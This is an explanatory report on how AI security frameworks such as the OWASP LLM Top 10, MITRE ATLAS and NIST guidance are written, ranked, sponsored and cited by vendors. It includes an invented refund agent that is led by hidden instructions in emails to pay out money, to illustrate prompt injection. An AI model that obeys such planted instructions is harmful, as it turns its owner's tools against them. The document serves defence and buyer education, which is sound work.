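# How AI security frameworks are developed, endorsed and adopted by vendors

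## What AI security frameworks are and what vendors can claim about them

An AI security framework is a published reference document that organises the threats to AI systems or the defences against them. Two examples are the OWASP Top 10 lists, which volunteers compile, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. Security teams use these documents to decide what to worry about and what to build. Companies that sell AI products, or tools to protect them, also cite the documents in their marketing, saying that a product "covers" a list, "aligns with" a standard or holds a certificate under it. The checking behind these claims ranges from none to an audit by an outside body that has itself had to prove its competence.

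### Why AI systems need frameworks of their own

Programmers can make ordinary software keep commands separate from data. SQL databases are the usual example. For years, attackers typed commands into web forms and got the database behind the page to run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by making it impossible for the database engine to treat a visitor's text as a command.

A language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream, and it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may well follow that instruction. This is prompt injection, in which input makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

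The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking outside text as data, or by training the model to give the developer's instructions priority. Filters for known phrases help less, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Buyers should therefore be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

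An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data, so it can act as well as answer. Pellory, an invented company, sells shops an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. If the agent could only draft replies, a hidden instruction in an email would produce a bad draft, but because it can issue refunds, a stranger could use such an email to take the shop's money. David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely mainly on ordinary code to limit the agent's actions. For Pellory, that code could enforce a fixed cap on refunds.

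Specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and MITRE took a similar position in October 2026, when they published ten design tenets for agents' identities and permissions. *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so even a careful vendor can't yet fully meet all ten.

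### Five kinds of framework

A risk list is a short ranked list of the most serious risks. The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, which first came out in 2023, has for each risk a description, some attack scenarios and advice on prevention. It suits a team that needs to know where to start. It has no pass mark. The list imposes no rules or certification requirements, as the OECD notes in its catalogue entry *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, so "our product passes the OWASP Top 10" is a sentence that nobody could verify. (The OECD adds that it does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue. Being listed somewhere respectable is not an endorsement either.)

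A threat catalogue is a structured collection of known attack techniques, usually much longer than a risk list and unranked. MITRE ATLAS is one, and NIST has a similar document in draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), with co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft, which NIST opened for comments until 18 December, has a new index of attacks on agents that lets readers cite a single attack precisely (NIST, 2026). Catalogues are mainly useful because they let a tester who reports an attack and an engineer who builds a detector for it be sure they mean the same thing. But a catalogue only includes attacks that have already been described, and it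 doesn't show whether a particular product resists them.

A team uses a threat modelling method to work out what could go wrong in a particular system. MAESTRO, which an individual author published through the Cloud Security Alliance, is an example. Pellory's engineers would trace the path from a stranger's email through the model to the refund tool, ask at each point what an attacker could do there, and write down their response. No other kind of framework examines the actual product as closely. But the results depend heavily on who does the work, and two teams may follow the same method and find different threats. A vendor who mentions only the method does not tell a buyer what the team found.

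Sets of controls are more concrete. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. At Pellory, one might be that a person approves every refund above £200. NIST has a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and plans to adapt it to five situations, including a single agent and several agents working together, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "AI".) The project's newest document, from January 2026, is an outline that covers predictive models, so vendors of agents have nothing final to build to. Even once a set of controls exists, an organisation can put every control in place and still not know whether the safeguards hold up under attack.

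A certification scheme adds specific requirements, rules about who checks them, and a certificate. Vendors can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, or under AIUC-1, an insurance-linked scheme for AI agents. A certified vendor can meaningfully say it passed, within the scope named on the certificate and as of the audit. A certificate can't guarantee that no attack will succeed, and a vendor that puts a new model into the product after the audit has changed what the auditor examined.

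### Who writes them

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, relies on volunteers. MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance are non-profits. AIUC-1 comes from a start-up. Individual practitioners have also had influence. The "lethal trifecta", a warning about three abilities that are dangerous when one agent has all of them, started as a blog post by the developer Simon Willison.

The many organisations that publish AI security guidance do not agree with one another. On 21 April 2026, OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and four other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance. According to the SANS Institute's announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), a practitioner may open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk". The members intend to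 settle common definitions of safety, security and risk without writing another framework.

NIST is a government agency but not a regulator, and most organisations use its frameworks by choice. Its AI Risk Management Framework has a companion playbook, and organisations may follow as many or as few of the playbook's suggestions as they like. Its older Cybersecurity Framework is compulsory for some users, because a 2017 executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies and some companies require it of their suppliers. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency neither certifies nor endorses products and services related to the Cybersecurity Framework, and it has no plans for a programme to assess them. A vendor that calls itself "NIST-compliant" on the basis of that framework is therefore reporting its own judgement, or that of a consultant it has paid.

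Vendors also write frameworks together. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, began in 2024 and had more than 40 partner organisations by February 2026, when Meta became a premier sponsor (OASIS Open, *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, 2026). Its working groups have published guidance on responding to AI incidents, on agents' identities and on how to divide responsibility for security. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have since joined its technical steering committee (CoSAI, 2026), so vendor groups and independent bodies are not entirely separate.

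Nvidia announced the newer Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source software, now runs it. By October its website listed more than 100 companies, though not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, as Tech.eu reported in *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The alliance's main publication so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) of 4 August 2026, a draft, open for comment, of a way for companies to report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* calls it a proposed set of guidelines, which could lead a buyer to expect a list of safeguards. The Linux Foundation, in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. SAFE's drafters, who include people from Cisco, CrowdStrike,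 Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, think it could later issue reusable tests and detection rules. For now a vendor can support SAFE or comment on it, but it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

### What a vendor can claim, and who has checked

Pellory's easiest option is to join an industry group. CoSAI accepts contributions from anyone, and its sponsors get representation on its governing board and technical steering committee. The Open Secure AI Alliance is a little stricter, since the Linux Foundation vets applicants. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia told Tech.eu that hundreds of companies were waiting to join, and that applicants are vetted because there are some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Membership may therefore mean that someone has checked Pellory as a company, but not that anyone has checked its refund agent. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open*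 (2026) is a real announcement of this kind, explaining why the software company joined the alliance. It also mentions that part of GitLab's AI code is public and that the company documents the attack paths against its own agents. Buyers can read both, and they are much better evidence than the membership.

A mapping, or crosswalk, takes more work. Pellory draws up a table that lists the ten OWASP risks beside its own features, and enters "input filter" for prompt injection. NIST uses the same technique to link its Cybersecurity Framework to other documents, item by item, and cautions that the links are neither exhaustive nor the only way to reach an outcome. Pellory's staff have checked only that each feature is related to a risk. The row on prompt injection can be accurate even if the filter is the phrase-blocking kind that David C warns about.

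A vendor can easily go further and make a coverage claim, such as "Pellory addresses all ten OWASP risks." This is stronger than the table because it asserts a result, and a customer who suffers an attack can hold the company to it. However, the claim has been checked no more than the table was, and "addresses" is vague. It might mean that the agent refuses hostile instructions nearly every time, or that it obeys them and then logs them.

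In a self-assessment, Pellory answers questions written by someone else and publishes the answers, for instance in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI registry. This is an improvement because Pellory no longer picks the topics, and a false answer stays in public view under its name. But Pellory's own employees still do all the checking. The same is true of a vendor that merely calls itself "ISO compliant". The consultancy Advisera points out in *Accredited ISO certification versus non-accredited* that a company can give itself this title.

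In an independent test, someone outside the vendor examines the product for the first time. Some fields have an established system for this. NIST does not certify IT products, but it does run validation programmes for some, such as cryptographic modules. The vendor sends the module to an accredited private laboratory, which tests it against a published standard. NIST then reviews the results and adds the module to a public list. Pellory would probably hire a security firm instead. Suppose the firm sends the agent 500 hostile emails and 12 of them trigger a refund. Pellory could truthfully advertise a block rate of 97.6 percent. Yet if each email has an independent 2.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one refund. The test also covers only one version of the agent and the attacks the testers chose, so a buyer needs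 to see those attacks as well as the block rate.

Corporate customers may also ask Pellory for a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. These cover security and, if the company wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "type 2" report also gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls worked over a stated period and, according to KPMG, includes any deviations. ContractPodAI (2025), for example, has a type 2 report on its AI-based contract management system for the year to 30 September 2024. The criteria are general, and the version in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* dates from 2017, five years before the term "prompt injection" was coined. An accountant could confirm that Pellory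 controls access to its servers without testing how the agent responds to a hostile email.

The strongest claim is certification by an accredited body. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is recognition by a higher body, such as UKAS in the UK, that the certifier is competent and impartial. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so the buyer should ask who accredited Pellory's certifier, and for which standard. If Pellory obtains an accredited certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier has audited how the company manages its AI and the accreditation body has assessed the certifier, but neither has necessarily attacked the agent. The security firm's result of 12 in 500 is therefore more useful to a shop that wants to know whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund.

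## How OWASP ranks the top 10 risks for language model applications

Steve Wilson founded the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications in 2023, taking the idea from OWASP's older top 10 for web applications. The third edition came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. The order of the ten risks matters because security teams use it to decide what to fix first, and because a high ranking for a risk makes it easier for companies to sell protection against it. Volunteers' votes determined the order in the first two editions. In the third, votes make up three-quarters of the score and incident records make up the rest.

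### The first two editions

In 2023 the volunteers had almost no incidents to count. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were then purely theoretical and that people had only a general sense of how the models worked. According to the introduction to the 2023 list, contributors wrote up 43 possible threats in about a month and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. Small teams then refined the entries, and the drafts went out for public review. Because the project was open to volunteers, largely the same people proposed the threats and voted on them.

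Wilson says that at the time, prompt injection seemed about as avoidable as SQL injection, but now compares it to death and taxes. David C holds a similar view.

The 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024. By then the project had more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*, a notice for an engineers' briefing. The contributors again ranked the risks by judgement alone. They added two entries, one on leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and one on weaknesses in embeddings, the lists of numbers that let an application search for documents by meaning.

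According to OWASP's page for the initiative, the volunteers meet weekly, each of the ten entries has its own Slack channel, and seven people are workstream leads. A volunteer who thinks the entry on supply chains leaves something out can argue the point in that entry's channel. But the project relies on the vote to decide whether supply chains matter more than misinformation.

### The 2026 method

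Wilson and Rock Lambros led the third edition, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026). Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the first time, the project had enough data for incidents to influence the ranking. The team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built programs, called classifiers, to read each record and assign it to a category. The team excluded 1,075 records, about 14 percent, because they lacked enough detail to categorize, which left 6,639.

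A vulnerability database lists software flaws, including some that researchers found before anyone used them to cause harm, while a harm database lists events that went wrong, often based on news reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) names several harm databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The "6,639 real incidents" in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) are therefore not necessarily 6,639 cases of harm.

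The vote kept 75 percent of the weight, and the incident data got 25 percent. The leads defend this split in the 2026 document by calling the list a consensus product, in which "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They also thought 25 percent was enough to move an entry noticeably when the vote and the data differed widely.

This example uses invented scores to show how much the split matters. It follows the simplest reading of "75/25", adding 75% of a risk's vote score to 25% of its incident score.

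| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Risk A, which worries practitioners but rarely appears in the records, ranks higher when the vote counts for 75% of the score and the records for 25%. It ranks lower if the vote's share falls below two-thirds, as it would with equal weights, so a fairly small change in the weighting would have reversed the order.

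By the same arithmetic, a risk with a perfect vote and no recorded incidents would score 0.75. A rival with the highest possible incident score would still need a vote above 0.67 to overtake it. The incident data could therefore do little more than narrow the lead of any risk that practitioners put firmly at the top.

According to ReversingLabs, the balance between votes and incidents determines every final position in the top 10. If so, whoever set the weights had more influence over the order than any single voter. If they chose the 75/25 weighting before seeing the incident data, the incidents were a real check on the vote, but if they chose it afterwards, they could have picked a weighting that kept the expected winner in first place.

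### What moved

All ten categories survived from 2025, one of them under a new name. The top two kept their places and the other eight moved.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, passwords or trade secrets |
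| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside has flaws or a hidden backdoor |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from or looks up |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests overload the service or run up an enormous computing bill |
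| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model makes a plausible mistake, and a person or program acts on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract the instructions and tool descriptions behind the application |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search feeding the model returns private or planted text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

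Excessive agency rose in the ranking because both the votes and the incident records supported a higher place. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most language model applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, whereas agents with memory and access to files had become normal by 2026. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, argues that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. That may be true of a system that repairs software under supervision, but it is a poor argument for letting Pellory's refund agent, the invented example from earlier, pay refunds of any size.

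Unbounded consumption climbed even further, and practitioners accounted for most of its rise. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out that one user request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, some of which the agent repeats when they fail. An attacker can therefore spend almost nothing and leave the victim with a large bill. Limiting requests per minute no longer helps much, so Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session and limits on an agent's steps.

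Improper output handling fell in the ranking even though its entry grew to cover programs that automatically fetch links from a model's output, which an attacker can use to smuggle data out. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created the OWASP tool DockSec, says the entry dropped because everything above it became more urgent. A rank only compares a risk with nine others and doesn't measure how dangerous it is, so the drop doesn't excuse a vendor that has neglected output handling.

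The incident data moved misinformation up from ninth to seventh. Voters had ranked it near the bottom and the data put it near the top, so seventh was a compromise. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells security testing, calls this gap between votes and data the widest in the list and says even seventh is probably too low. The leads argue that a false answer used to mislead its reader, but now it may go straight into a tool call. For example, if Pellory's agent invents a generous returns policy, it may then pay refunds under it with no attacker involved.

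Because of these changes, it matters which edition a vendor means. "LLM07" was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation in 2026. Hidden context exposure also covers more than the entry it replaced, since it includes tool descriptions and policy text that the application retrieves. A product that dealt with every entry in the 2025 edition may have gaps under the new one, even though no category is new.

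In August, vendors could easily have mistaken the 2025 edition of the list for the current one. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the 2026 edition was on one page of OWASP's website while the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. The main page had not changed a week later. The 2026 edition does make the list's mappings to other frameworks easier to check. Invicti notes that a single appendix now maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks and names the version of each, so a later revision of MITRE ATLAS, for example, does not change what a mapping means.

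### Why so few prompt injections appear in the records

Prompt injection would not have made the top 10 based on incident counts alone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the leads explain, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". They call this a "defense effect". The explanation is reasonable enough, since a low incident count is not a reason to relax the defenses that may be keeping it low.

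A low count could also mean that attackers seldom try prompt injection. The count therefore doesn't support Invicti's reading of it as a measure of how much companies spend on defence, or Patel's view that it shows the defences are working.

Some of the leads' other findings also don't fit the explanation well. Wilson says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance probably isn't keeping the numbers down. Perhaps the injections succeed but the surrounding system stops the model from doing anything serious. Yet the leads moved excessive agency up to third because damage is occurring where models have too much power, which suggests that many companies haven't limited what their models can do.

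Sensitive information disclosure is also hard to square with the idea that strong defences keep injections out of the incident record. Companies surely work hard to prevent leaks of customer data too, yet the vote and the record agree closely on that risk. One possible reason is that privacy laws often require a company to report a leak of personal data, while a company whose chatbot obeyed a stranger can usually keep quiet. If so, the difference would be due to reporting rules and would not be evidence of how good anyone's defences are.

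Figures on attempted attacks would be the best test. If companies published how many injections they blocked and how many got through, many attempts with few successes would support the leads' view that defences explain the low count, while few attempts would count against it. Researchers could also compare companies, because if the leads are right, those without defences should suffer many more successful injections per system. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, so successful attacks should be relatively common there once attackers start using it.

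The count for prompt injection could be low because of how records are labelled, even if defences had no effect. Suppose that an email tricks Pellory's agent into refunding £5,000. The cause was a prompt injection, but the loss came from the agent's power to make large refunds, so a classifier might well file the record under excessive agency. If the email had extracted customers' addresses, the record might go under sensitive information disclosure. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that sorts the ten risks into ways into a system, conditions that amplify an attack, and final impacts. Several entries can therefore describe different stages of a single attack. If each record gets only one label, that label could easily describe the impact instead of the way in, because victims notice the impact and journalists write about it.

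The 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort might also matter. They outnumber the roughly 664 records that each category would have had if the 6,639 sorted records had been split evenly among ten. Injections could be especially common among the unsorted records, because a report that a chatbot "behaved strangely" may leave out the text that caused the behavior.

The choice of databases also matters, because a typical entry in a vulnerability database concerns a particular product that its maker can patch. An injection against one company's customised chatbot often has no version number and no patch, and the company may never learn that it happened. New European rules will fill only part of this gap. Constantin explains that since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are actively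 exploiting a vulnerability in a product. The Act does not govern how a customer sets up an agent, so an attack on a shop that gave a sound product far too many permissions could go unreported under the new rules.

The rules for what counts as an incident can raise or lower the numbers. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 entries, links each entry to the 2025 OWASP list and other frameworks. It draws on the same kinds of source as OWASP's collection, so the two may overlap. According to PyPI, the software library that hosts it, the dataset includes real attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and testers' findings that involved no harm. It also has one entry for each probe in Nvidia's scanning tool garak. Testers often use prompt injection, so these rules could make it look very common. The dataset leaves out harms that involve only bias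 or unfairness. It allows several OWASP labels per entry, which avoids the problem of the £5,000 refund.

Strong defences may well explain some of the missing injections, but labelling and reporting seem at least as likely to explain the rest, and the incident count doesn't show how much each contributes. David C's technical argument, that models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, is a better reason to keep prompt injection first. The leads would have a stronger case if they relied on that argument, because it doesn't depend on incident data.

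### Should the vote count for three-quarters?

There are good reasons to give practitioners' votes more weight than incident records. A ranking based on incidents would have been nearly empty in 2023, and in any year it would underrate attacks that researchers had demonstrated but criminals had not yet started using. Practitioners also know about incidents that never become public. A consultant who has handled five injection attacks under confidentiality agreements can't add them to a database, but can take them into account when voting.

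Public records are also biased. Misinformation may rank high partly because false answers from chatbots are easy to notice and make good news stories. A raw count also gives the same weight to an embarrassing answer and a ruinous one, which is why MIT's tracker rates the severity of each harm. Giving incidents half the score would have been risky because only one year of sorted incidents was available.

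The vote may be a poor guide to which risks cause the most harm. Patel told ReversingLabs that it reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while incidents show what has caused harm. People who defend against prompt injection every day will naturally think of it first. So the "defense effect" may have a counterpart among voters, in which working against a risk makes it seem larger. Voters would likewise underrate misinformation, since security teams have rarely had to check whether a chatbot's answers are true.

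The voters are also a narrow group. OWASP describes the contributors to the 2026 edition as hundreds of AI security experts. The project's figure of 30,000 members comes from LinkedIn. It measures the project's audience and has little to do with how many people vote. A hospital manager or lawyer who has dealt with the consequences of false AI output might rank misinformation differently, but few such people join a security project's weekly meetings.

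Many of those who take part work for companies that sell security products. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both that job and his role in the OWASP project in mind when weighing his case for the new ranking. Michael Bargury, one of the seven workstream leads, is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In OWASP's announcement, Bargury says that excessive agency's third-place ranking "tells enterprises where to start". Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, says in the same announcement that it contributed to the list. Some of these companies also sponsor the project.

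None of this shows that anyone voted for a risk in order to sell a product. The incident data supported the rise of excessive agency, and Wilson's advice does little to promote Exabeam. He recommends giving agents read-only tools where possible, confining each request to the user's own permissions, and having a person approve anything that would be hard to reverse. It seems more likely that people have a subtler bias and judge a risk by the part of it they work on. Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, which sells identity and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that containing a fooled model is fundamentally a question of identity and authorisation. Hayes may be right, but a few hundred voters with similar jobs could share such a bias without noticing, and adding more voters from the same companies would not remove it.

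Publishing the two rankings side by side, with the number of voters from each kind of employer, would help readers more than adjusting the 75/25 split. Readers could use whichever ranking suited their situation. A bank that already limits what its models can do might care more about the incident record, while a start-up with a new kind of agent might prefer the practitioners' guesses about attacks that haven't happened yet.

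The leads' main advice does not depend on the order of the risks. They open the 2026 document by telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't break anything important. A vendor that sells only a filter for hostile prompts can truthfully advertise that it works on OWASP's number one risk, but a customer who buys the filter and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged would not be following the document's main recommendation.

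## OWASP's refusal to endorse products, and the place of its sponsors

OWASP does not endorse products, so a company that sells a filter for hostile prompts may not advertise that OWASP approves of it. OWASP's *Branding and Logo Usage Guidelines* state that the GenAI Security Project, the part of OWASP that publishes the list, "does not endorse any product, services, or tools". The project also takes money from companies that sell AI security products, prints their logos in its documents and runs a directory of such products. These practices don't break the rule as written, but buyers may mistake them for endorsement.

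### What a vendor may write

The project's guidelines are mostly about names. A company that cites one of the project's documents must name the project, give the document's title and link to the original. It may not redraw or recolour the logo. OWASP rejects "OWASP Red Teaming Initiative" as a name for one of the project's own working groups because the shortened name could confuse people about who governs the group.

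The OWASP Foundation, the non-profit that owns the name, has stricter rules. Its word mark guidelines require a company to sign a licence before using the name or logo. The company must not use either in a way likely to suggest the Foundation's endorsement, or put "OWASP" in the name of a company, product or website. One clause still contains a drafter's reminder to "insert the best email and/or phone number", which may mean that few people consult the guidelines.

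The older rules in OWASP's *Marketing/Resources*, kept on the Foundation's archived wiki, dealt with coverage claims much more directly. A vendor could not use the brand to suggest that a product complied with OWASP's materials or helped customers comply. It also could not claim that a narrow feature covered a broad category. For example, a product that stopped forced browsing, in which an attacker guesses the addresses of hidden pages, could not claim to address all of access control. Unfortunately, the current word mark guidelines have no equivalent, even though many claims to cover the LLM list overstate narrow features in the same way.

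OWASP lets others use the text of its lists much more freely than its name. It publishes the text under open licences, usually Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike. OWASP (2017) used version 4.0 of this licence for that year's web Top 10. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the text if they credit the source, note any changes and release adaptations on the same terms. Pellory, the invented seller of a refund agent, could print the ten risks in a paid training course without asking permission.

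The licence also gives no permission to imply that the licensor sponsors or endorses anyone reusing the text, and it does not cover trademarks. They must credit OWASP, but the credit is not a sign of approval. OWASP (2017) invited readers to re-analyse the data behind that year's web list and publish their own version, adding, "Just don't call it the OWASP Top 10".

Here are two sentences that Pellory might put in an advertisement:

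- "We tested our refund agent against attacks described in the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project."
- "Our refund agent is OWASP-approved."

Pellory could use the sentence about testing if the tests took place and the advertisement linked to the list. The Foundation's demand for a signed licence is unlikely to prevent this, since trademark law generally lets a company name someone else's work in order to refer to it. "OWASP-approved" is forbidden because OWASP never gives approval. "Our agent addresses all ten OWASP risks" is harder to judge. The archived rules would have prohibited it if Pellory's features dealt with only part of each risk. Under the current rules, it depends on whether readers are likely to take the claim as an endorsement.

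Pellory can't get a certificate from OWASP either. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, part of a draft standard for verifying the security of applications built on language models, says OWASP does not certify vendors, verifiers or software. Other firms may offer assessments against the standard if they don't call them official. OWASP recommends that assessors get access to the source code, the system's architects and an account for each type of user. It also wants their reports to include failed tests, and considers the output of automated tools insufficient on its own. A buyer who hears that a product "passed an OWASP assessment" should ask for that report.

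Only the Foundation can enforce its trademarks, by withdrawing a licence or going to court. The GenAI project asks its community to look out for misuse. The closest public example of enforcement is the Foundation's response to a marketing campaign in 2015, but the formal penalty was against one of OWASP's own projects.

### What sponsors pay for

OWASP's projects have long been short of money. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) describes an open letter whose writers threatened to start their own community unless the Foundation's board produced a plan within 30 days. The Foundation then had nearly $3 million in cash but reported only $5,368 in income for its "flagship" projects. In November 2024 OWASP (2024) introduced sponsorship for the LLM project, saying the Foundation could give it only limited resources. Eleven companies signed up at the start, including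 Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Lakera. OWASP (2025) announced nine more the following April.

OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* gives these annual prices:

| Sponsor | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Start-up with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

Even the cheapest sponsorship costs more than the flagship projects' reported income in 2023. If a larger company buys a sponsor, the fee rises to match the new owner's size, but the fee never goes down.

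According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, a sponsor gets its logo in every document the project produces, a page on the project's website, joint webinars and a badge for its own site and publications, but no influence over how the project is governed. So a sponsor is mainly buying reputation, and OWASP's 2024 announcement openly promised that sponsorship would enhance a company's standing "as a thought leader in the industry".

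Some other OWASP projects offer sponsors more influence. SAMM, a model for assessing how well an organisation builds secure software, lets its top sponsors pay for team members' time and gives them a "significant say" in what those members do, according to OWASP's *Enhance Your Brand's Commitment to Security by Sponsoring SAMM*. The OWASP AI Exchange lists taking part in developing guidelines, standards and regulations among its sponsorship benefits. The GenAI project doesn't advertise anything comparable, and a company can send volunteers to work on its lists without paying.

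Sponsors also appear in the project's publicity. OWASP ended its announcement of the 2026 list with statements praising OWASP from executives at five companies: Evoke Security, Palo Alto Networks, PromptArmor, WitnessAI and Zenity. OWASP doesn't praise the companies' products, so the announcement respects the non-endorsement rule, but it is still useful advertising. Palo Alto's statement comes from its vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, so the name of the company's AI security product appears in OWASP's press release. Vendors' employees, including Wilson, also help to lead the project.

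Sponsors can use the connection in their own marketing. The security company Trend Micro announced its Gold sponsorship in *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP* and called it a partnership. The headline is easy to misread as saying that OWASP had ranked something made by Trend Micro. A separate Trend Micro paper, *Securing the Future*, explains how the company's Vision One platform "addresses" the risks in the 2025 list. A hurried reader could come away from either document believing that Trend Micro has OWASP's approval, even if neither claims it.

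OWASP (2026) reported in March that larger security firms had bought five former sponsors. Zscaler bought SPLX, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, F5 bought Calypso AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. OWASP said the acquisitions highlighted "the foundational role" of its frameworks in shaping the AI security market.

That conclusion is weak. Three of the five were among the eleven original sponsors, so about a quarter of that group had been sold within 16 months. This rate may be high or normal for young AI security companies in those months, and OWASP gave no figures for similar companies that never sponsored it. Start-ups that can afford sponsorship may be the ones that attract buyers anyway. More plausibly, the list gave buyers and sellers common names for the risks, which would have helped a large firm decide what to buy. It is odd for a project that endorses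 no products to cite the sale of its sponsors as evidence of its own importance. F5 appeared in the same announcement as a new sponsor and as the host of a party for the project during the RSA security conference.

### The product directory

The project's directory began as a market guide. Dark Reading's *OWASP Releases AI Security Guidance* describes the first edition as a broad reference that sorts existing and emerging security products into categories. By September 2026 the project had turned it into an interactive directory, with separate views for generative AI, agents and red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OWASP doesn't explain in its announcement what a product must do to be listed or whether anyone tests it first, so a buyer can safely conclude from a listing only that the product exists and has been categorized.

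Mindgard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, made a much bigger claim about its listing in the early 2025 edition, calling OWASP's recognition "a significant endorsement" and a testament to its credibility. This is hard to reconcile with the project's rule.

The same post claims that Mindgard covers nine of the ten risks in the 2025 list, all except the supply chain. That is more specific than most coverage claims, and the company deserves some credit for leaving one out. However, Mindgard describes excessive agency as weak authentication, insecure interfaces and inadequate access controls. OWASP's entry is about models with too much power, and a chatbot with perfect authentication could still have too much power over a company's bank account. The mismatch shows that a vendor can claim to cover an OWASP entry without describing it correctly, though it doesn't prove that Mindgard's tests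 miss the risk.

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming*, which the project promoted in its March 2026 announcement, is probably more useful to a buyer than the directory. It explains how to assess companies that sell red-teaming services or automated testing tools, so a buyer can use it to judge a company like Mindgard directly.

### The Benchmark dispute

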